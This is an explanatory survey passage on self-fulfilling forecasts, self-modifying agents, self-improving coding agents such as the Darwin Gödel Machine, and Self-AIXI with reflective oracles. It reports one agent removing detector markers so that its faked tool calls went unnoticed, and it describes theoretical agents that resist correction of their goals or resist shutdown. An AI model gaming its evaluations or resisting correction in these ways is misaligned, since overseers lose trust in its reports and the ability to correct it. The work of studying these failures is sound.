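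A different scoring rule can fix this for events with two outcomes, if there is a known limit on how strongly the report affects the chance. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential functions to do this. Under the proper score e^(90p) × (1/90 + y − p), the best report in the first example is 0.6, which makes the true chance 0.59. This cuts the error to one percentage point, although the report is still ten points from the fixed point. A steeper exponential would shrink both gaps. But this rule is already extreme, because the outcome changes the score about 10³⁹ times as much after a report of 1 as after a report of 0. For events with more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

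### Stopping the forecaster from optimising its influence

Treutlein and Hudson change what the forecaster optimises instead of how it is scored. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for reporting p when the true chance is q. The forecaster in the examples above picks the p that maximises S(p, f(p)), so it takes credit for changing the chance. Alternatively, it could treat the chance as given and look for a report p* that is the best response to the chance it produces:

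p* = the p that maximises S(p, f(p*))

When a prediction affects the chance of the event it predicts, a predictor can look for a report that scores best with that chance held constant. In machine learning, this corresponds to a stop-gradient, which treats part of a formula as constant when working out how to improve the rest. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the reports that satisfy this condition are exactly the fixed points, meaning the reports that equal the chance they produce. This follows because, under such a rule, the best report is q when the chance is q.

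In the first example, a forecaster that starts by reporting 1 sees a chance of 0.95 and reports that next. The chance then falls to 0.905, and each later report closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 0.5.

Ordinary training can work in the same way. If engineers adjust a model to score better on outcomes that have already occurred, the adjustment ignores the model's influence on those outcomes. Reinforcement learning that compares the scores of different reports accounts for this influence, so it finds the report with the best score. Engineers who try many training methods and keep the one with the best total score may also select, without noticing, a method that steers outcomes.

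*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes using language models as predictors. The proposal relies on a related assumption, that a pure predictor makes each output the best prediction it can and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. A trained model may not behave this way in new situations, and Treutlein and Hudson warn that it may pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on.

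When there are several fixed points, a stop-gradient does not determine which one the forecaster reaches. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the chance of a run after a forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. An AI that maximised the quadratic score would announce that a run was certain, which would make a run 94.6% likely. With a stop-gradient, a forecast that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. The 10% and 90% points are attractive because nearby forecasts move towards them, while the 60% point is repulsive because nearby forecasts move away from it.

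The stop-gradient keeps the AI from deliberately choosing a harmful fixed point, but it may still end up at one. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the safest forecasters would predict only things they cannot influence.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

If several beliefs would each make themselves true, an agent could choose the one with the best consequences. Abram Demski has set out this idea as FixDT, short for fixed-point decision theory. Instead of starting with one set of probabilities, the agent starts with a function b, which gives the probabilities it expects to be correct if it adopts the probabilities p. Its choice of p must satisfy two constraints:

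- Epistemic constraint: p must be a fixed point, so b(p) = p.
- Instrumental constraint: among the fixed points, p must give the highest expected utility.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives an example in which Bob is about to jump over a chasm and his chance of success equals his confidence. Every level of confidence is accurate, so the epistemic constraint rules out none of them. Under the instrumental constraint, Bob should then be certain that he will succeed. Similarly, the newspaper should forecast a 10% chance of a bank run. But if the chance of an event is 0.05 + 0.9p, where p is the agent's confidence that it will happen, only p = 0.5 is accurate. The agent must then be 50% confident, even if it wants the event to happen.

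FixDT can treat ordinary actions in the same way. Suppose a robot's motor runs whenever the robot is confident that the motor will run. "The motor will run" and "the motor will stay off" are then both self-fulfilling, and the robot acts by adopting whichever belief leads to the better result. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent whose hand follows its beliefs should believe that it will take the 10.

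This works only if b is accurate, and Demski doubts that an agent can always learn an accurate b from experience, because the agent sees only the results of the belief it adopts. Suppose the newspaper gives some weight to a false hypothesis, on which the chance of a run is always halfway between the forecast and 90%. In the bank example, if this hypothesis has just 16% of the weight and the true function has the rest, the combined b has only one fixed point, at 90%. The newspaper must then forecast 90%, and runs follow nine times in ten. Both hypotheses predicted that rate, so the false one never loses weight, and the newspaper never learns that a forecast of 10% would also have been accurate. As in the five-and-ten problem, a false belief about the better option persists because the agent never takes that option.

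Demski is more hopeful about attractive fixed points. When a forecast is near one, the true probability is even closer to it, so the evidence favours hypotheses that move the forecast towards that point. Near a repulsive fixed point, the evidence moves the forecast away. An agent might therefore learn only the attractive points, although a repulsive one could be much better for the agent.

One reply accepts this limit and sketches how an agent restricted to attractive fixed points could learn which of two devices it controls when the other behaves like a fair coin. Another suggests finding repulsive fixed points by exploring around them, since beliefs that push outwards in every direction must have a fixed point somewhere in the middle. Demski objects that an agent can confirm a fixed point it doesn't already believe in only by temporarily adopting a belief it expects to be false, which would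 break the epistemic constraint.

Deliberately biasing forecasts towards good outcomes might make those outcomes easier to reach. But if the newspaper cut every forecast of bank runs by 10%, readers who noticed could undo the cut, and the published figures would no longer be the newspaper's real estimates.

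## Does an agent that can rewrite itself keep its goals?

An agent that can edit its own code chooses both its next action and the agent that will choose later ones. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that an intelligent system would protect its goals, because a future self that shares a goal is more likely to achieve it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and proved that it holds only for agents that forecast and judge their future in a particular way. Later work showed that even those agents can drift from their goals if they make small mistakes.

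### Three ways to judge a rewrite

In Everitt and colleagues' model, one part of every action affects the world, and the other picks the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the discounted total of these scores. It can make any change to itself at any time. Ordinary learning does not count as a change, because a Q-learning agent, for example, updates its estimates by a fixed rule.

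Everitt and colleagues compare three agents, which differ in how they forecast their later actions and in which utility function they use to score the results:

- The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- The ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but forecasts as if its present policy will stay in charge whatever it changes.
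- The realistic agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but forecasts what its changed self will really do.

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns reward by winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that assigns 1 to every situation. Suppose that, by its original utility function, the agent earns 0.6 a step while it tries to win and would earn 0.1 a step if it stopped caring. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a constant reward adds up to ten times its per-step value, so continuing to play well is worth 6 and not caring is worth 1. If the agent enters the command while making its usual move, it still earns 0.6 for that step, and its changed self takes over from the next. The original utility function values this at 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

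| Agent | Value of keeping its goals | Value of changing them | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes them |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps them |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent, which judges future outcomes by the utility function it will have then, can do no better than to change that function so that everything has a utility of 1. A chess-playing agent that did this would have no reason to play well. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to switch off. A better self-model would not help, because the same result holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts how the change will affect its behaviour.

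The ignorant agent judges outcomes by the right standard but has a false model of itself. The model leaves out how a rewrite will affect what the agent does, so the agent has no reason to avoid a harmful rewrite and may damage itself by accident.

The realistic agent refuses the offer because it would lose more games after the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties at random. It also allows harmless edits, such as one that makes the agent run faster, so designers do not have to penalise every change.

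### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem assumes a perfectly rational agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility, calculates that utility exactly and knows which actions will modify the agent itself. Such an agent can evaluate any successor, so it avoids the difficulty of proving that a successor can be trusted. The theorem also covers only the situations that the agent reaches, so a successor may have terrible plans for situations that its own choices rule out.

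Even if the agent is perfectly rational, the guarantee protects only its utility function, not the information that feeds into it. The realistic chess agent will not change what counts as a win, but it might alter the chess program so that the program reports wins.

The agent also protects a bad utility function as firmly as a good one. If the designers specified its goals wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct them. If they meant it to learn its goals over time, it may rewrite itself to stop learning and keep its current goals. It may also remove random exploration from its behaviour, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

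### How small mistakes can grow

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) kept this model but dropped the assumption of perfect rationality. For each of four imperfections, they calculated how much value the agent could lose from step t onwards, without discounting for the steps already past. The last column below uses γ = 0.9 and, where it applies, ε = 0.01. With these values, the largest possible loss is 10, except in the last row.

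| Imperfection | Worst-case loss from step t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimisation: choices fall up to ε short of the best total value | ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1−γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 10 by step 67 |
| Wrong utility function: scores are off by up to ε a step | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 |
| Wrong beliefs about the world: the chances of the next observation are off by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 1.65 |
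| Impatience: the agent's γ is below the correct value, γ* | about (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1−γ*) | about 87 out of 100 if γ* = 0.99 |

In the third row, the error is a total variation distance. In the fourth, k is the number of steps it takes for the agent's own discounting to halve a reward's value, which is about 6.6 when γ is 0.9. An agent with that discount rate might choose seven steps of good scores followed by nothing over seven steps of nothing followed by good scores forever.

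Only the loss from imperfect optimisation depends on t. Suppose an agent's later policies will lose an amount δ from step t onwards. Discounting shrinks that loss to γ^(t−1) × δ when the agent looks ahead from the first step. An agent whose first choice may fall short by ε in total can therefore accept any δ up to ε/γ^(t−1). With γ = 0.9, this limit grows about tenfold every 22 steps:

| Step | Worst-case loss |
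|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 (the maximum) |

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit. In one example, each policy in a series installs the next. The first 66 act perfectly, and the rest do nothing useful. The agent then loses everything it could have gained after step 66, which is worth 10 at that point. Valued from the first step, that loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or slightly less than 0.01, so the agent was almost perfect by the standard that applied when it started.

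A slightly wrong utility function does not cause this kind of decline if the agent optimises perfectly, because the agent never adopts a successor that looks worse by its own standard, and that standard does not change. It can lose up to 2ε at each step, because it may overrate a bad option by ε and underrate a good one by ε. If one option is worth 1 and another 0.98, both may appear to be worth 0.99, and the agent may take the worse one every time. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted loss is 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, whether counted from step 1 or step 1,000.

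These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect optimiser will deteriorate this badly. The loss matters only to someone who cares more about later steps than the agent does. If the discounting reflects what people want, they lose at most 0.01. The loss is a problem when designers add discounting for convenience, perhaps because optimising the distant future takes too much computation. Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. With γ = 0.99, the maximum possible loss is 100, and in the worst case the loss reaches that level at step 918.

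The contrast with agents that cannot modify themselves also depends on Tětek and colleagues' requirement that a fixed policy stay within ε of the best in every situation. Without this requirement, a fixed policy could work well for 66 steps and then stop. A self-modifying agent's first policy can meet the same requirement and still be replaced by successors that do not.

Finally, the limit on the loss at each step applies to an average over everything the agent might encounter. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, an agent could rewrite itself to fail completely after an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening at the first step. The expected loss would be about 0.009, which is within its margin of error, but if the event happened, the agent would lose nearly everything.

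### Where a wrong self-model fits

The four imperfections do not include a wrong self-model. Tětek and colleagues define an agent's beliefs as covering only what it will observe after each action, and their calculation uses the agent's actual later policies rather than its predictions of them. An agent can therefore have perfect beliefs in their sense and still misjudge what it will do.

A wrong self-model seems to belong with imperfect optimisation because it does harm by making the agent choose worse actions, as when the overconfident agent put off its job. Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent is an extreme case, since its false forecast can make it lose almost everything. If this classification is right, self-modification can increase the harm from errors in a self-model, but not the harm from errors about the world.

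Tětek and colleagues do not assume that an agent knows how unreliable its choices are. They ask whether an agent that did know would be more reluctant to modify itself, and leave the question open. In their model, knowing this might not help, because the agent would make the same errors when reasoning about its errors.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-rewriting program called the Gödel machine in 2003. It may change any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. *Goedel Machines* argues that such rewrites are globally optimal, within the limits of what the machine can prove. In practice, nobody can prove, for example, that a new search tool will make a language model a better programmer.

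Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proofs with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the resulting agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

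Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on a subset of SWE-bench, whose tasks involve fixing real software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and a routine for making several attempts and choosing the best. These changes also helped on other tests. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score.

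Selection still inflated the best agent's score. That agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full set, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. The optimizer's curse predicts this pattern, but adaptation to those 50 tasks would also produce it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine does not directly test whether an agent keeps its goals. Its agents rewrite their tools and instructions but not the language model, and a fixed outer program selects which agents to build on. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, that program evaluates each agent's actual behaviour by a standard the agents cannot edit. However, the standard is a proxy, and an agent may be able to interfere with the evidence used to score it.

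### A perfect score without the result

One agent did interfere when Zhang and colleagues used their system to fix a different fault. When given long inputs, the language model sometimes made up tool calls and test results instead of using its tools. To detect this, the researchers made the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the model's own text contained these markers, the model was imitating a tool call. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks for avoiding such imitations and using real tools.

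After 150 rounds, the second-best agent scored 1.67. Its predecessors had improved the logging, and it had partly solved the problem honestly, for example by deleting imaginary tool calls from the output. The top agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rewrites. It had disobeyed its instructions and removed the markers the detector looked for in the log, so the model's invented tool calls continued undetected.

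The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. The case is an example of reward hacking, and it matches the gap in Everitt and colleagues' theorem because the agent left the scoring rule alone and changed the rule's input. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) contains a similar formal result, in which the true score can fall because the proxy differs from the objective, even though the system never modifies its goals.

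### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a second proxy, using an agent's benchmark score to predict what that agent's descendants will achieve. It favours high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that an agent that is good at programming will also be good at reprogramming itself.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this forecast is poor. They measured the correlation between each agent's score and the best score among its descendants, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. They did this for the Darwin Gödel Machine, for an earlier system called SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent) and for their own method:

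| Method of choosing parents | Correlation on 60 SWE-bench tasks | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (agent's own score) | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| SICA (agent's own score) | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (scores of the whole clade) | 0.778 | 0.626 |

A clade is an agent together with all its descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine adds up the passes and failures of every agent in a clade and builds on agents whose clades have a high pass rate. It can choose a mediocre agent with successful descendants over a high-scoring agent whose descendants make no progress. When calculating the correlations between predictions and results, the researchers left out the branch that contained the best descendant, so that no result was used to predict itself.

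The advantage is less clear than these figures suggest, because they give more weight to agents with more test results. Without that weighting, the correlation for the clade method on SWE-bench is 0.512, not far above 0.444 for SICA and 0.406 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. A clade also has more test results than a single agent, so some of the improvement may come from less noise rather than a better idea of what makes a good parent.

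The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50% for SICA, when each had the same starting agent and 800 task evaluations. It solved only two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but used less than half the computing time. Wang and colleagues also prove that knowing exactly how good each agent's best descendant would be is enough to reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's proof-based machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources.

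### Successors in 2026

Later systems made larger gains and let agents rewrite more of themselves. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the clade method but let agents learn from several test runs at once, including those of agents from other branches. This raised a small open model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model itself. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the same system reached 78.3% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks. It started from a different language model than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, so the two final scores do not show which method is better.

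In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that tells an agent what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let agents edit that procedure too. Agents that had practised reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots then learned to grade mathematics, a task new to them. After 50 rounds, the median score of their best offspring was 0.63, while the offspring of untrained agents stayed at 0. Transferring only the improvement procedure worked almost as well, with a gain of 0.62, so the agents had become better at improving agents, not only at their old tasks. In the main experiments, the agents could not change the evaluation or the choice of parents. The researchers also hid the final test tasks, but warned that this "does not eliminate gaming of the training proxy".

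Researchers disagree about how to protect the process that selects which rewrites to keep. The system in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) rejects any rewrite that touches the benchmark or the code that runs it. AIDE², the system described in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that any fixed test invites reward hacking, so its system improves the evaluators along with the agents and checks each new evaluator against known correct answers. The method in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) inspects changes and combines compatible ones without using task scores to decide which to keep, because repeated selection on one benchmark may favour tricks that work only there.

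Selecting agents on a proxy does not always make them more inclined to cheat. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a line of agents that rewrote themselves and measured how often they cheated when asked to speed up code for graphics chips, a kind of task not used to select them. The cheating rate was 55% for the first agent, 39% for the 47th version and 32% for the 85th, compared with 39% for an agent designed by people. The experiment does not identify which rewrites caused the fall, so another line of agents might not change in the same direction.

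## Can an ideal agent learn an accurate model of itself?

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps its goals because it correctly forecasts what its changed self will do, but their theorem assumes that the forecast is correct. To find out how an agent could learn to make such forecasts, theorists have studied universal agents, which have unlimited computing power and assume very little about their world. Such an agent can learn to predict itself if its hypotheses include its own actual policy, but it may never find out what it would do in situations it avoids.

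### AIXI and Self-AIXI

AIXI gives every computable environment a weight, with more weight for simpler ones. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted the observation well. To choose an action, it searches through all possible futures for the best plan. No computer can carry out this procedure.

AIXI also treats itself as outside its world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. AIXI plans its later actions but never predicts them, which is a weakness if something interferes with them. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those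 rooms, planning each time to behave properly.

Self-AIXI predicts its later actions instead, and takes the action that would be best if its mixture of policies, ζ, chose all the later ones. After each action a, it updates the weight of every policy π:

new weight of π = old weight × π(a | h) / ζ(a | h)

Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the earlier choice between doing a job now, for a payoff of 6, and deferring it, for a payoff of 10 if its later self does the job. The agent's self-model gives a weight of 70% to a diligent policy, which always does deferred jobs, and 30% to an unreliable one, which does them half the time. The agent therefore forecasts a 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% chance that it will do a deferred job. It expects 8.5 from deferring, so it defers. Later, doing the job is worth more than skipping it, so the agent does it. This raises the weight of the diligent policy to 0.7/0.85,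 or 82%. Each completed job doubles the odds in favour of the diligent policy, which reach about 2,400 to 1 after ten jobs.

In general, Self-AIXI improves in the same way. The best available action is worth at least as much as the average value of the actions its self-model ζ predicts, so the agent tends to do slightly better than ζ predicts. The self-model then learns to predict the better behaviour, and the next choice improves on that. Once the self-model predicts the agent perfectly, the agent is taking the best action given how it will act later. If this is true in every situation, the policy is optimal, because if a better policy existed, the agent could improve by changing a single action in some situation.

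Catt and colleagues also compared computable approximations of the two agents in five small environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

### Choices the agent never makes

The self-model learns only from situations the agent reaches. If the agent in the example had started with a weight of only 10% on the diligent policy, it would have done every job immediately, like the earlier pessimist, and never discovered that it was reliable.

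In Wyeth's starker example, "sink or swim", an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. If the agent is unsure what it will choose, it may stay on the shore forever. AIXI would jump in because it assumes that it will carry out its plan. Wyeth sees a trade-off, since an agent that simply trusted its later self would also trust it in the radioactive room.

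Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, assuming that the agent is "sensible off-policy". The agent's shortfall is the value of the best policy minus the value of its own. Being sensible off-policy means that the expected shortfall after the most damaging next action is less than 1/γ times the expected shortfall after the agent's usual action, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the first can be at most about 11% larger than the second. Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the condition practically assumes the conclusion, because it builds in the knowledge that the agent would swim if it jumped, which it has never done.

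### The grain-of-truth problem

The proof also requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's hypotheses must include its real policy. If that policy starts with weight w, the self-model's total expected error over all time, measured by KL divergence, is at most ln(1/w), or about 6.9 for a weight of one in a thousand. Because this total is finite, the expected errors must fade as the agent gains experience. There is no such limit if the real policy starts with zero weight.

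It is hard to give Self-AIXI a grain of truth, meaning a self-model that includes its real policy, because that policy depends on the self-model. Suppose the self-model includes every computable policy. The mixture of all these policies is not computable, so the policy that Self-AIXI derives from it may not be among them. Adding that policy changes the mixture, which can change what the agent does, and the resulting policy may also be missing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop for two players who model each other. The solution has to be a fixed point, a set of policies that already contains the best policies an agent could derive from it.

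Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who posed the problem in 1993, gave a small example. Two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each strategy in the set cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player betrays, then betrays forever. A player who expects the other to betray from round 20 may do best by betraying from round 19, which is also a strategy in the set. For decades, researchers found only small sets like this one and proved several results about what larger sets could not do.

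### Reflective oracles

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved the problem with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "is the chance that this program will output A greater than p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the chance is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the chance is exactly p, it may answer at random.

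The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output A, then output B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output B, making the answer false. If it always answered no, the program would always output A, making that answer false too. The only consistent oracle answers yes half the time. The program then outputs A exactly half the time, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random. The oracle's forecast is correct, but it predicts the program's output no better than a coin toss.

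An agent can use the oracle to estimate any such chance by asking about different values of p. Each answer halves the range, so 20 questions can find the chance to within about one in a million. Some programs run forever without choosing an action. The oracle assigns their missing probability to the available actions, so every program defines a complete policy.

Programs with access to the oracle can follow any computable policy. They can also follow a mixture that gives weight to every policy such programs can follow, and the best responses to that mixture. The policy of an agent that uses the oracle to predict others, or itself, is therefore among the hypotheses the agent considers.

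*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, fills gaps in the 2016 proofs and applies the method to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. In repeated games with known rules, players who start with these hypotheses and respond optimally to their beliefs end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. For example, in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, players who care mostly about the current round learn to choose heads about half the time.

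This result requires every player to use the same oracle, because different oracles can give different answers to the same question. The paper describes this assumption as hard to justify for humans, though perhaps less so for people who share a culture. It is easier to justify for a single agent modelling itself, because that agent can use one oracle throughout.

### Repairing Self-AIXI

The same paper corrects an error in one of Catt and colleagues' formulas. The original formula calculates an action's value using the current weights of the policies, without first updating them on that action.

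Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be diligent or lazy, and is considering a course worth 10 if the agent finishes it and nothing otherwise. A diligent policy signs up 90% of the time and always finishes, while a lazy one signs up 10% of the time and never finishes. The alternative to signing up is worth 6. Under the uncorrected formula, the weights stay at 50% and signing up is worth 5, so the agent declines. Under the corrected formula, signing up is evidence of diligence, which raises the weight of the diligent policy to 90% and the value of signing up to 9, so the agent signs up.

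The formulas differ just as intervening and conditioning did for the share trader. The corrected agent could therefore make the trader's mistake, because it signs up when the value is high, whether or not it is diligent. Unlike an agent that declines, though, it will find out whether it finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* treats the uncorrected formula, which conflicts with the rest of Catt and colleagues' paper, as a slip.

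The paper also uses a reflective oracle to construct a set of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues had assumed that such a set exists but had not shown it. The paper does not prove the assumption about off-policy behaviour.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the need for that assumption by making Self-AIXI explore. With a small probability τ, the agent picks its action at random. If there are two actions and τ is 0.1, each action has at least a 5% chance at every step, so any particular sequence of three actions has at least a 0.05³ chance, or one in 8,000. An error about what would follow those actions therefore adds at least 1/8,000 of its size to the average error of the agent's forecasts. As the average error falls to zero, errors about such sequences must disappear too. Discounting makes the distant future almost irrelevant, so the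 argument only needs to cover sequences of limited length.

Kim and Lee conclude that the agent's value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value, and that less exploration allows a smaller ε. The policy must still be among the agent's hypotheses, which a reflective oracle can ensure.

They prove the same kind of result for a new agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction). AIQI directly predicts how much reward will follow each action, without separate models of its environment and its policy, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. For a margin of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, with γ = 0.9, their proof allows AIQI to explore on at most one step in 2,000.

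Even rare exploration can be dangerous. If one of two actions is always fatal, an agent that explores at random once every 2,000 steps will take that action after about 4,000 steps on average. The guarantee still holds, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation, and no policy can do better once the agent is dead. Catt and colleagues chose a weaker standard of success for Self-AIXI, noting that agents that meet some stronger standards are certain to die.

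AIQI also has a weakness that AIXI lacks. If another agent generated its records, AIQI learns what each action is worth when that other agent acts afterwards. This is the error in the three-cards game, where the model estimated the value of a first diamond from how random players would continue. AIXI can learn about the environment from another agent's actions and then plan its own. Kim and Lee prove that, in some cases where AIXI would eventually perform optimally, AIQI never comes close to optimal performance.

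### Predicting actions and observations together

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from those about its environment. An agent that is part of its world might instead treat its actions and observations as one sequence produced by the same laws. Wyeth and Hutter study a simple version, joint AIXI, which predicts the whole sequence with a mixture of programs.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on an environment that copies the agent's last action, 0 or 1, and returns it as the reward. A person would soon notice the pattern, but they prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will match the action. The probability it gives to the whole series of rewards falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI learns this environment whatever the actions are, because it weights hypotheses only by how well they predict observations. Joint AIXI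 also weights them by how well they predict actions, so a program that describes the environment correctly can lose weight by predicting the agent's actions badly.

Joint AIXI assigns some probability to programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Normalisation rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose joint AIXI assigns 60% to the correct reward, 0.1% to the wrong one, and the remaining 39.9% to the sequence ending. After normalisation, the probability of the correct reward is 0.6/0.601, or 99.8%. Wyeth and Hutter show that with normalisation the agent learns any deterministic environment, even if an adversary chooses its actions. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

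The original failure may never occur in practice. It requires a sequence of actions that no program could generate, chosen to mislead the agent, whereas a working agent chooses actions to gain reward. In the copying environment, an agent that always chose 1 would get the highest reward every time and produce a very predictable sequence. Nobody has proved that joint AIXI would behave this way.

A reflective oracle removes this difficulty by letting the agent's hypotheses include its own actions. According to Wyeth, joint and separate beliefs then differ only by a constant factor. An agent that starts with separate beliefs can approximately learn that its actions and its world are connected, and one that starts with joint beliefs can learn that they are not. It is less clear what happens if such an agent reads its own source code and becomes nearly certain what it will do. The agent never gives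 an action zero probability, so it avoids the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem, but its estimates for very unlikely actions could be strange.

### Agents that resemble one another

Joint beliefs matter most when the world contains similar agents. In Meulemans and colleagues' theory, each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent's own policy and any other agents. When the agent considers an action, it gives more weight to universes where it would take that action. If those universes also contain agents like it, it also changes its forecast of what they will do.

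In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of the same agent play each other. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the other player's choice is independent, betraying always scores higher. But if the agent believes there is a chance s that the other player will make the same choice, the expected score is 3s for cooperating and s + 5(1 − s) for betraying. Cooperating is better when s is above 5/7, or about 71%. An agent certain that it faces an exact copy expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from betraying.

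The agent expects others to resemble it because it favours simple hypotheses. If a program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies might take 1,020, because the description can include the program once with an instruction to run it twice. A universe that pairs it with an unrelated program of the same length takes about 2,000. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting weight, so the universe with two copies begins with about 2⁹⁸⁰ times the weight of one with any particular unrelated partner. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior of this kind always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment.

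This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory recommends betrayal, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. The evidential argument holds only if the players really are similar. The trader's purchases were good evidence about the price only when an expert made them, but a copy's choice comes from the same program as the agent's. An agent that overestimates the similarity will lose by cooperating. If the other player's choice matches only half the time, the average payoff is 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for betraying.

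Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents have a grain of truth, they approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. This does not guarantee cooperation, because two copies that always betray each other may never learn that if one had cooperated, the other would have too. The agents reach an equilibrium based on their true similarities only under further conditions. Meulemans and colleagues provide the grain of truth with a new predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, as an alternative to reflective oracles.

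### Agents with limited computing power

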